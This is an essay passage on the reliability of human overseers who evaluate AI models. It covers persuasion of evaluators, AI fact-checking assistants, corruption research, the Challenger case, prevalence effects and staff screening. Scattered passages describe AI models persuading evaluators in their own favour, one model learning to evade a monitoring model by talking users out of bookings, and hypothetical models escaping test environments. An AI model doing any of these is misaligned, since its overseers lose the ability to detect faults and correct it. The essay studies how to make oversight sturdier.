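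The models in the persuasion experiments were also told to persuade, an instruction that an evaluator would not give to a model under test. A model under test would need another reason to argue in its own favor, such as training that had rewarded it for winning approval. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a model could do to an evaluator than of what a typical model does.

### Can an AI assistant protect the overseer?

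An AI assistant might be able to check 37 factual claims during a 14-minute conversation, which no person could do. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search rate the accuracy of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Schwardmann's results suggest that even a somewhat flattering assistant can help people reconsider a first impression.

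How much an assistant helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator working alone catches 70 of every 100 false explanations and the assistant catches 80. If their mistakes are unrelated and the evaluator acts on every warning, together they catch 94. If the assistant misses only explanations that also fool the evaluator, they catch 80. If the evaluator stops checking and the model under test is good at fooling the assistant, the assistant might catch only 50, fewer than the 70 the evaluator would have caught alone.

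An assistant may well have the same fault if its developer trained it on similar ratings or built it from the model under test. Williams and colleagues found a related problem when they used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from a model's training data. This worked fairly well when the harm was obvious, such as encouraging drug use. In a booking task, the filtering stopped the first model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model often didn't flag as harmful.

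The second model in that experiment influenced what the first one learned. An assistant that only advises an evaluator would not influence the model being evaluated unless the developer also trained on the assistant's verdicts. Evaluators therefore have a reason to withhold the assistant's detailed judgements from the developer, even though the developer could use them to fix real faults.

It is also hard to predict which faults an assistant will catch. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the team's own model, whose flaws arose during ordinary training. An assistant that finds every error planted in a test may likewise miss errors that ordinary training produces.

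Evaluators may also come to trust the assistant too much. Velez and colleagues found that users' average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month, before it tried to persuade anyone. The increase was small, but an evaluator might use an assistant every working day for years. The reluctance to argue that Tomaino describes could also apply to the assistant, so an evaluator who challenges the model under test might accept the assistant's summary without question. If evaluators recorded their own verdicts before seeing the assistant's, they could at least measure how often it changes their minds.

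Evaluators can get some protection without a second AI. In the 2025 study, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and in the 2026 contest AI lost its lead when it had to keep to human length and speed. Evaluators could ask a model for one short written explanation, with a reference to the log for each claim, instead of discussing the case with it. They would have less chance to probe a weak answer, and limits on length and speed alone would still leave the model about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

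## What long tenure and power do to an overseer

An evaluator who resists a model's arguments today may be less careful after ten years in the job. Small breaches of the rules can grow into large ones, and standards can shift without anyone noticing. Power over other people may also make an overseer more selfish. All three ideas are popular, but the quality of the evidence varies a good deal.

### Small breaches and sudden ones

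In the familiar story of corruption, small lies grow into large ones. An evaluator rounds 2.04 percent down to 2.0 and years later certifies 5 percent as 1. A 2016 brain-imaging experiment supports part of this story. Its 55 participants looked at pictures of jars of pennies and advised a partner how much money each held. In some rounds they earned more if they exaggerated, and they believed their partner didn't know this. Their exaggerations grew over the 60 rounds, but only when exaggerating benefited them. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, also responded less and less to a lie of a given size.

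Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, tested whether people eventually stop deciding case by case whether to be dishonest. Participants judged which side of a box held more dots, and one answer paid ten times as much as the other, right or wrong. In the first experiment 19 of 36 students ended up giving the better-paid answer every time, and in the second 15 of 78 participants did. These participants also answered faster after the switch, as if they no longer looked at each case. In a third experiment, 45 percent of those who could see their running earnings ended up always giving the better-paid answer, compared with 10 percent of those who could see how often they had picked each side. An agency could try something similar by showing evaluators how many borderline cases they have decided in a developer's favour.

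Corruption can also start with a large act. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017), students played the head of a construction company bidding for a $120,000 contract. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, some students could invite the official in charge on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others had to begin with a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and could add the holiday afterwards. Both routes cost the same, but students were much more likely to buy the full advantage when they could do it in one step. Three more experiments, two of them with real money, gave the same result.

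These findings are compatible, because dishonesty may grow among people who have started even if few people start when doing so requires several separate wrongs. If 40 percent of overseers would accept a small favour and half of those would later accept a large bribe, the gradual route corrupts 20 percent. A sudden offer that 30 percent would accept is more dangerous than that, even though the small favours do escalate. Limits on gifts address only the gradual route. The students in the bribery game were offering bribes, so the experiments are a less direct guide to the people who receive them.

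Research on dishonesty has a poor record, which limits how much weight any of these studies can bear. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) analyses 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimates that only about 38 percent would be significant again in an exact repeat. *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants could not reproduce a well-known finding that people cheat less after listing the Ten Commandments. Journals have also retracted several papers, including a 2012 article, co-written by Ariely, on honesty declarations.

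That retraction doesn't concern the penny-jar or dot experiments, but Ariely worked on both, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* describes an experiment in which dishonesty tended, if anything, to decline over time. The bribery result comes from four experiments with open data, but a single team ran them all. It seems safest to assume that escalation happens to some people under some conditions, and to guard against sudden large offers as well.

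### How NASA came to accept a dangerous seal

An overseer's standards can decline without any dishonesty. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from one of the booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known for years about damage to the O-rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) examines why NASA managers went ahead with the launch after engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, objected the night before. According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that the managers had broken no rules and had not understood the danger, contrary to the obvious explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under pressure.

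Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would find damage to the seals and record it as a possible danger. They then reviewed the evidence, made a repair or an adjustment, and formally accepted the remaining risk. The shuttle flew and came back. When the next flight showed somewhat worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had accepted last time rather than with the original design. Small increases in accepted damage could add up to a large one that nobody had approved, as can happen when an evaluator grows slightly more forgiving at every release.

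The safe returns seemed to confirm each decision. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because its repeated fixes appeared to work. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the disaster. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 38 percent of the time (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). The record was therefore weak evidence of safety, though it probably felt strong to people who had worked on every flight. By the evening before the launch, the engineers had to persuade managers that launching was unsafe, and they didn't have enough cold-weather data to do it.

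This is one case, and Vaughan studied it because it ended in disaster. Organisations constantly accept small departures from a design, and many of those decisions turn out well. But in a later preface, Vaughan describes a similar process before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Her book had been out for seven years by then, so a published account of the problem was evidently not enough to prevent it.

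An AI developer could follow the same path. Its first model escapes from a test environment once without doing harm, and the evaluator accepts a fix. The next model escapes three times, and the evaluator asks whether this is much worse than last time. A limit written before the first release would help, if the evaluator compares every model with it and has to justify any change to the limit separately. Otherwise, each harmless escape will make the next one easier to accept.

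### When violations become rare or common

Standards can also become stricter without anyone intending it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

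One of the experiments came closer to real oversight. Participants played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, as a developer's models improve, an evaluator might start to flag answers that would once have passed. This would be unfair to the developer and hide the improvement, but it wouldn't let a dangerous model through.

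The opposite trend is more worrying. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call a dot blue. An evaluator whose developer's models deceive users a little more each year may therefore count fewer borderline cases as deception.

Overseers who see mostly harmless cases can also become more lenient if they learn whether each decision was right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. When they were told after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that many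 of their mistakes are false alarms. They had registered their plan in advance and found much the same with rounded and bumpy shapes, so this result is better supported than most of the research on cheating.

People show the same leniency when they search for rare dangers. In a simulated baggage check cited by Lyu and colleagues, people missed many more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 2 percent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines 62 such results, found that larger falls in prevalence went with larger shifts in judgement, and that feedback increased those shifts.

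People who oversee AI usually get one-sided feedback. If a monitoring system flags 1,000 conversations a week and two are dangerous, an evaluator who dismisses all of them is right 99.8 percent of the time. The developer will complain about a false alarm within days, but a missed danger may go unnoticed for years. None of these experiments tested one-sided feedback, though it would probably make people even more lenient. An agency could balance the feedback by planting known dangerous conversations among the real ones and promptly telling evaluators which they missed.

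### Does power corrupt, or reveal?

Many experiments on power have asked people to imagine having it or to remember a time when they did, and participants may have acted as they thought the researchers expected. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real control over other people's money. In their first experiment, 162 business students acted as leaders who decided what they and their followers would earn. A leader with one follower could gain 50 points by making the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that was more profitable for the leader and more harmful to followers. The estimated chance of choosing a harmful option was 39 percent for leaders with the least power and 78 percent for those with the most.

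The second experiment lasted 15 rounds. Beforehand, only about 3 percent of participants thought a responsible leader would choose the harmful option, and the researchers told everyone this result. Some leaders gained more followers after five rounds and a more harmful option after ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option, 47 percent of those with little power avoided it throughout these later rounds, compared with 19 percent of those whose power grew. Leaders whose power stayed the same behaved about as well at the end as at the beginning, so time alone seems to have had little effect over this short period.

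Power may not have changed the leaders' character. The additional followers shared the loss, so each lost 20 points instead of 60 when the leader took the same 50. The additional option let the leader take 150 points. Powerful leaders could therefore gain more or do less harm to each person, and either might sway a leader whose preferences had not changed. The result still matters because powerful posts outside the laboratory also offer larger temptations. But it suggests that limiting what an overseer can gain from a decision may work better than replacing overseers before power changes them.

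Others think power mainly reveals what people were already like. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which power led people to behave more selfishly if they cared less about being moral or saw relationships as exchanges. Their own results only partly support this. Leaders who scored higher on honesty in a personality test made fewer harmful choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them as their power grew. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, and Mead (2018) also cites testosterone as a reason only some people misuse their position.

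The second experiment had only 168 leaders, so it could easily have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. Even so, its result is a reason not to assume that someone who behaved well in a junior post will behave equally well in charge of an agency. These findings apply more to a regulator who can hand out contracts or favours than to an evaluator who can only stop a release, since the evaluator gains nothing directly from doing so.

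### Ten posts over ten years

A small yearly risk becomes a large one across many people and years. If an overseer has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, the chance of going ten years without failing is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. The chance that ten such overseers all go ten years without failing is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

The 2 percent figure is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that every overseer faces the same risk every year, and that one overseer's failure doesn't affect another's. If the ten could only be corrupted together, by a single influence, there would be an 82 percent chance that they all stayed sound and an 18 percent chance that the public had no sound overseer left.

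The calculation also counts failures that someone later discovers and repairs. If audits expose half of the failed overseers each year and the agency replaces them with sound ones, failed overseers hold about 4 percent of posts at any time in the long run. All ten overseers are then sound about 68 percent of the time. Finding failures quickly can therefore help a great deal even if nobody knows how to prevent them.

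Replacing overseers on a schedule does not reduce the 13 percent if the risk of failure is constant, because a newcomer is as likely to fail next year as the person they replaced would have been. In that case, a fixed term only limits how long an undiscovered failure lasts. Fixed terms do prevent failures if the risk rises with time in the post, as it would if favours, friendships and accepted exceptions built up.

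Imagine that the risk of corruption is 0.5 percent in an overseer's first year and rises by half a point every year after that. Each newcomer also has a 6 percent chance of making a serious beginner's mistake in the first year. For one post over ten years, the results are:

| Length of term | No corruption | No beginner's mistake | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 54% | 51% |
| 2 years | 93% | 73% | 68% |
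| 5 years | 86% | 88% | 76% |
| 10 years | 76% | 94% | 71% |

Five-year terms do best here, but shorter terms would do better if the risk of beginner's mistakes were smaller, and longer ones would if corruption rose more slowly. The laboratory studies can't provide these numbers because most lasted an hour or two. An agency could estimate them from its own records by rechecking old cases and comparing the errors of new and experienced staff.

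### What happens near the end of a term

A fixed term also weakens the threat of dismissal. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the premium of $45,000 a year over twenty years deterred a $100,000 bribe. Over a five-year term, the premium would have to be $180,000 a year to do the same. By the start of the final year, the overseer would have only $180,000 left to lose, which would deter a bribe of no more than $20,000. Reeck and Ariely describe an earlier study in which people cheated more when they thought they had reached their last opportunity, though the study covered only short series of choices.

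Someone whose term is ending also needs another job, and the overseen party may be the most likely employer. A forfeitable pension would discourage bribe-taking, as it would for overseers near retirement. If going to work for the industry also meant losing the pension, such jobs would be less tempting. Another option is a single long term, like the 15 years served by the head of the US Government Accountability Office, which is long enough that many holders won't need another career. A renewable term is riskier because the overseer has to please whoever decides on the renewal.

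Staggered terms preserve some experience, as the overlapping postings of nuclear inspectors do, but they also let experienced staff pass on their habits. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation. A newcomer remains an outsider only briefly, so an agency could have each new evaluator rescore some of their predecessor's cases using only the written standard, before colleagues explain how the office usually decides such cases.

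## Can personal incorruptibility be relied on?

Fixed terms and rescored cases guard against overseers who may go wrong. These safeguards would matter less if an agency could appoint incorruptible people, meaning people with a stable disposition to judge faithfully despite any inducement, threat or persuasion. Hurwicz believed that such people exist but are rare.

An agency that relies on incorruptibility as its safeguard assumes five things:

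1. Some people resist every pressure they are likely to meet in the job.
2. The agency can identify these people before appointing them.
3. They stay that way in office.
4. Their resistance to familiar pressures predicts resistance to stronger and better-aimed ones.
5. Enough of them will serve to fill the posts that matter.

The safeguard fails if any of these is false. Even if all are true, an incorruptible evaluator can still make an honest error or correctly apply a test that the industry has weakened.

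### What people do when nobody can catch them

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one, because people are just only when they can't safely be unjust. He presents this as the common opinion and hopes Socrates will refute it.

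Glaucon also explains why the claim is hard to refute. Just people usually enjoy a good reputation and its rewards, so an observer can't tell whether they care about justice or the rewards. He therefore imagines a man who stays just even though everyone believes he is wicked and tortures him for it. Agencies couldn't run that test. Their candidates earned their good records in jobs where honesty was usually rewarded, so the records are weak evidence of how the candidates would act if it weren't.

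Experimenters have since given thousands of people something like the ring for a few minutes. A participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result and earns more for some results than for others. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If heads paid $10 and tails paid nothing, 100 honest people would collect about $500, and 100 people who all reported heads would collect $1,000. At the average rate in these studies, 100 people would collect about $617.

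Glaucon was therefore wrong about most people, at least when the sums are small. But he was partly right that people care about appearances. Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people tell the truth. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who falsely claimed a win rose by almost 30 percentage points, probably because a win looks less suspicious when wins are common. People also lied less when the researchers could see the true result. The best explanation was that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. If evaluators are similar, they may be most tempted to issue a false certificate when nearly every model passes, because one more pass would attract no attention.

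People also differ widely around these averages. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had Danish students guess the results of dice rolls and report their guesses only after seeing the dice. They estimated that 14 to 17 percent of the students barely cheated, while 17 to 23 percent cheated practically every time. Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, found that about half of their participants looked for chances to cheat and took them. Another 40 percent didn't look for such chances and stayed honest when they had one.

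### Does anyone have a reliable character?

Some philosophers think behaviour depends much more on the situation than on the person. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, described an experiment in which someone dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin slot helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Doris also drew on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers didn't know were fake. In a standard version, 65 percent continued to 450 volts. Harman (1999), in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, went further and denied that there is any evidence for character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in.

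Some of this evidence now looks weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that the dime study had replication problems, although other experiments also found that a good mood makes people more helpful. In a 1969 laboratory study, 70 percent of people who were alone when they heard a woman cry out in the next room helped, compared with only 7 percent of those who were with a stranger who did nothing. But in security camera footage of 219 aggressive incidents in public places, at least one bystander intervened 91 percent of the time. On average, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so the footage is better evidence that someone in a crowd will help than that any particular person will.

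Doris accepts that people behave consistently when a situation repeats. He calls these dispositions local traits and doubts only that they form general traits like honesty or courage. An inspector with a local trait might refuse every cash bribe for thirty years and then overlook a violation to help a friend.

Defenders of virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character at the centre of morality, most often reply that virtue is rare. Michael DePaul argues that Plato would have predicted results much like these. Others suggest that Milgram's volunteers acted on a competing virtue, such as obedience, which they wrongly put ahead of compassion. That may excuse the volunteers, but it wouldn't help the public much. If an evaluator certifies a dangerous model as safe out of loyalty to a colleague, the public is still misled, even though that loyalty may be a virtue.

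Doris answers that if hardly anyone can be virtuous, the theory loses much of its appeal as a guide to how people might live. He doesn't claim, however, that the experiments rule out a few truly virtuous people, and the first assumption requires only that some exist. That assumption is plausible, though nobody has tested anyone against every pressure an overseer might face. But the rarer such people are, the harder they are for an agency to find.

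### Screening for a rare quality

Past honesty is some guide to future honesty. *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,916 people who were given three chances to cheat, up to three years apart. The tasks varied, and the reward was sometimes money and sometimes an escape from tedious work. In most cases people were strongly consistent, and personality questionnaires helped to predict who cheated. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies with 5,002 participants to measure how closely cheating is linked to the personality trait Honesty-Humility.

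These participants had no job at stake, but applicants to an agency do, and they can easily guess which answers make a good impression. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, compared several measures of honesty among government nurses in India whose attendance had been checked at random over two years for an earlier experiment. The nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery did not predict who was fraudulently absent, but a dice game did. Each nurse rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for higher numbers, and those who reported above-average totals were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent. This difference is too small to reveal much about a single applicant. The game would also stop working if agencies used it for hiring, because applicants would learn to report ordinary totals.

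Lie detectors are meant to be harder to fool. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an imaginary organisation with 10,000 staff, of whom 10 are spies:

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
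| Strict about false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the sensitive setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. On the other setting, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of the staff correctly but misses most of the spies. The council's example also assumes a more accurate polygraph than the research supported.

Passing the test is still some evidence of loyalty. On the sensitive setting, about one in 4,200 of those who pass is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 of all staff. An organisation with plenty of applicants might accept losing one loyal person in six for that improvement. An agency that tests AI could not do so as easily, because it recruits from a small number of specialists.

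Testing works much less well for an agency that wants to find the rare incorruptible person than for one that wants to avoid the rare spy. Suppose that one applicant in 100 is incorruptible, and that a test approves 80 percent of these people but also 16 percent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 applicants, it approves 80 who are incorruptible and 1,584 who are not, so fewer than 5 percent of the people it approves are incorruptible.

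Aldrich Ames, an American intelligence officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*, he explained his expensive lifestyle by saying that his wife's family was rich, and for some time nobody seems to have checked. A later Senate report, summarised by the Los Angeles Times (1994), found that he had passed even though some of his answers appeared deceptive. He topped a list of 29 suspects when a joint investigation began in 1991, but the investigators took ten months to ask for his financial records, which would probably have been better evidence than either polygraph.

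The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal staff. It thought the tests might still deter some wrongdoing and prompt some confessions, mainly because people believe they work. But it warned that the same belief could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* still listed ending such screening as one of several options for Congress.

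The American military monitors people who work with nuclear weapons more continuously. Under its personnel reliability programmes, it examines their medical and work records before certifying them. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues have to report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, and commanders can suspend anyone whose reliability is in doubt. The military may then notice problems that no entrance test could have found. It also doesn't depend entirely on certification, since a separate rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon.

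Certified people can still behave dishonestly. In 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known that others were cheating. Their commanders treated anything short of a perfect score as a failure. Nothing suggests that any of these officers would have misused a missile. They seem to have been reliable with the weapons, which were the programme's main concern, but dishonest about the tests, which is closer to what Doris would expect.

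### Larger and better-aimed pressures

The third assumption is that honest people remain honest in office. Long tenure and growing power can both put this in doubt. Thielmann and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they cover three years at most. Ames had worked at the CIA for more than two decades before he approached the Soviet embassy in April 1985. By his own account, he first considered spying the previous winter, when he was worried about debts and a divorce, and he planned to do it only once, for $50,000. Even a perfect test of his past conduct when he joined would have found no spying, because he had not yet done any.

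It is even less certain that someone who resists small temptations will resist large ones. The largest stake in the lying experiments was $50, and up to that amount its size made very little difference. Abeler and colleagues scored reports on a scale from 0 (what an honest group would report) to 1 (what a group of determined liars would report). The average was 0.234. Each extra dollar raised the score by 0.003 in comparisons between treatments within the same study, and lowered it by 0.005 in comparisons across studies.

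Both effects are tiny for a stake of a few dollars. If the within-study estimate held for larger stakes, everyone would lie as much as possible once the stake had grown by about $255, whereas if the other estimate held, people would become more honest as the stakes rose. Neither is believable for a job offer worth $1 million, which is 20,000 times the largest stake anyone tested. The experiments are good evidence that many people won't lie for $50, but we can infer almost nothing from them about what people would do for much larger sums.

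Overseers may not be able to predict whether they would resist pressure. Milgram described his obedience experiment to people who had not taken part and asked when they would stop giving shocks. On average they expected to stop at around 150 volts, and none expected to go beyond 300. They also thought that at most 1 or 2 percent of people would continue to 450 volts, but 65 percent of participants did. An evaluator who sincerely promises never to give in may therefore be wrong.

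The kind of pressure matters as well as its size. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Isabel Thielmann explains that earlier researchers found little consistency in dishonesty because they compared very different situations, whereas her team compared similar ones. An agency could therefore learn something about how a candidate would respond to a bribe from how they handled money in the past. It would learn much less about how they would respond to a threat against a child, or to an AI system's persuasive explanation of a suspicious log.

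Plato wanted to test future guardians by exposing them to terrors and then to pleasures. Such tests can cover only the pressures that examiners think of, while the overseen party can keep searching for one that works. Suppose a candidate has a 98 percent chance of resisting any one kind of pressure, independently of the others. The candidate has a 90 percent chance of passing tests of five kinds (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), but only a 36 percent chance of resisting all fifty kinds that a determined company might try (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The company may need fewer attempts if it knows the candidate well enough to choose the right pressure first.

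### Who wants the job

Even with a perfect test, an employer can choose only from the people who apply. Hanna and Wang played their dice game with 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. About a third reported totals that an honest person would reach only about 1 percent of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job, and those who were less generous in another game were also more likely to want one. Competitive exams would not have solved the problem, because the link between cheating and wanting a government job was about as strong among able students as among others.

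The pattern was the opposite in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries. Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others. Barfort and colleagues found that the less honest students cared more about money, and Danish public service pays less than private work. When the researchers asked students to choose between the sectors at different relative wages, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. Becker and Stigler's pay premium could therefore make each overseer more reluctant to take a bribe while attracting more people who would consider one.

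Both studies measured students' job preferences, not the jobs they later took, and two countries are too few to establish a general rule. But the contrast makes sense, because dishonest applicants can expect extra income in a service where officials often take bribes and have very little to gain from a clean one with modest pay. If this is right, recruitment tends to preserve whatever standard of honesty an agency already has. The low pay at a new agency for testing AI might discourage people who care mainly about money, but the prospect of a later job with a developer might attract them.

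The chance of hiring at least one corruptible person also rises with the number of posts. Suppose that 20 percent of applicants would take a bribe, roughly the share of Danish students who cheated nearly every time. A test fails 80 percent of these applicants and, by mistake, 16 percent of the honest ones. About 5.6 percent of those who pass would still take a bribe. If the agency fills ten posts from this group, the test raises the chance that all ten are honest from 11 percent to 56 percent, but a developer that needed only one corrupt evaluator would still have a 44 percent chance of finding one.

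### Designing for knaves

In the essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that, in designing a government's checks, "every man must be supposed a knave". He did not believe that everyone is a knave, and found it strange that a maxim should be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this by arguing that people are more honest in private than in public life. Concern for their honour restrains them as individuals, but party members who do wrong for the party's sake keep the approval of everyone whose opinion they value.

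Hume's explanation applies to people who would never take money for themselves. An evaluator might refuse a bribe and still soften a report because colleagues think bad publicity would hurt a good cause. A test of personal honesty would probably miss this, since the evaluator gains nothing and feels no guilt.

James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, made a similar argument in the 51st of the *Federalist* papers (1788). "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", he wrote, and since men also run the government, it needs internal checks. He wanted to give the officials in each branch the means and the motive to resist the others, so that their ambition would partly make up for a lack of virtue. But he still thought a republic needed virtue, and in the 55th paper he wrote that republican government depends on people's better qualities more than any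 other form does.

One reason to agree with him is that somebody has to carry out the checks. If the plants in Gujarat had bribed the staff who did the back-checks, those readings would have been as worthless as the auditors'. Checks can reduce the number of honest people an agency needs, but some are still needed. An agency with 100 evaluators and five people who recheck their work depends mainly on the honesty of the five.

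Another objection is that treating people as knaves may turn them into knaves. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that people who behave well because they think it right may stop caring when rules imply that nobody expects it of them. Economists call this crowding out.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people respond to being controlled. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who received double the amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. When the available minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 points if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed it. The minimum forced the most selfish agents to give something, but many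 others gave less than they otherwise would have, apparently because they resented the distrust.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden costs of control* and mostly found smaller losses, usually not enough to make control backfire. The game also differs from most oversight, because a minimum of 10 points leaves the agent free to decide about the other 110. The checks in the field studies covered the conduct that mattered most, and closer checking made auditors more truthful in Gujarat and reduced theft in Indonesia. Crowding out is a reason to design checks carefully, but hardly a reason to drop them when a false certificate could do serious harm. An agency could recheck a random sample of everyone's work, including the director's, so that a recheck doesn't imply suspicion of anyone in particular.

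Checks might even strengthen honesty. If people want to be seen as honest, as Abeler and colleagues found, a recheck gives honest evaluators a way to show it and makes it harder for a dishonest evaluator to keep a good reputation.

### Integrity as one safeguard among several

Relying on integrity alone is very different from using it alongside other safeguards. Suppose again that 20 percent of applicants would take a bribe, and that a screening test reduces this to 5.6 percent of those appointed. The agency can also have an honest second team recheck every certificate, which exposes 80 percent of the false ones. If a developer offers a bribe to get an unfit model approved, the chance that it obtains a false certificate and that nobody exposes it is:

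| | No recheck | Recheck |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 20% | 4% |
| Screening | 5.6% | 1.1% |

Screening is worthwhile even when the agency rechecks everything, because it reduces the remaining risk by almost three-quarters. But an agency that introduced screening and dropped its rechecks, confident that its staff were now honest, would raise the risk from 4 to 5.6 percent. The National Research Council warned about this kind of overconfidence. Any real test of future honesty is also likely to be worse than the screening in this example.

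Plato did not rely on the guardians' character alone, even though Glaucon, in the *Republic*, finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Besides being tested and carefully educated, the guardians would own nothing beyond what they strictly needed and live together on fixed pay, in houses that anyone could enter. Few people would accept such a life today, but the reasoning is still sound, because good character lasts longer when people face less temptation.

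Overseers can apply the same reasoning to themselves. Doris imagines a flirtatious colleague inviting a married person to dinner while the person's spouse is away. Someone confident of their fidelity might accept, but Doris thinks it wiser to stay at home, because people are poor judges of what they will do after a few drinks. An evaluator could likewise refuse private dinners with a developer's executives, and might ask the agency to forbid them so that refusing doesn't seem rude. Someone who takes their own weakness seriously in this way may be a safer appointment than someone who is sure they would resist temptation.

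An agency can also make pressure easier to resist. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two authority figures gave contradictory orders after the shocks reached 150 volts, and the volunteers stopped immediately or one step later. They were presumably no more virtuous than the people who went on to 450 volts in the standard version, but one of the authority figures was telling them to stop. A written rule or a colleague's support might similarly help an evaluator resist an executive who is pressing them to sign.

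Integrity matters most where no rule tells the overseer what to do. Suppose an evaluator notices that the agreed test leaves out the long tasks in which a model is most likely to deceive people. If the evaluator runs the test correctly and keeps quiet, anyone who rechecks the work will find nothing wrong. An honest evaluator would point out the gap without being asked, even if the developer objected and the agency did not want to hear it.

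## Whistleblowing as a check on failed oversight

Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. They can expose an overseer's failures as well as a company's, and they often know about those failures long before anyone else. For example, if an evaluator warns their agency about a gap in its test and the agency ignores them, they can go to a legislator, a prosecutor or a journalist.

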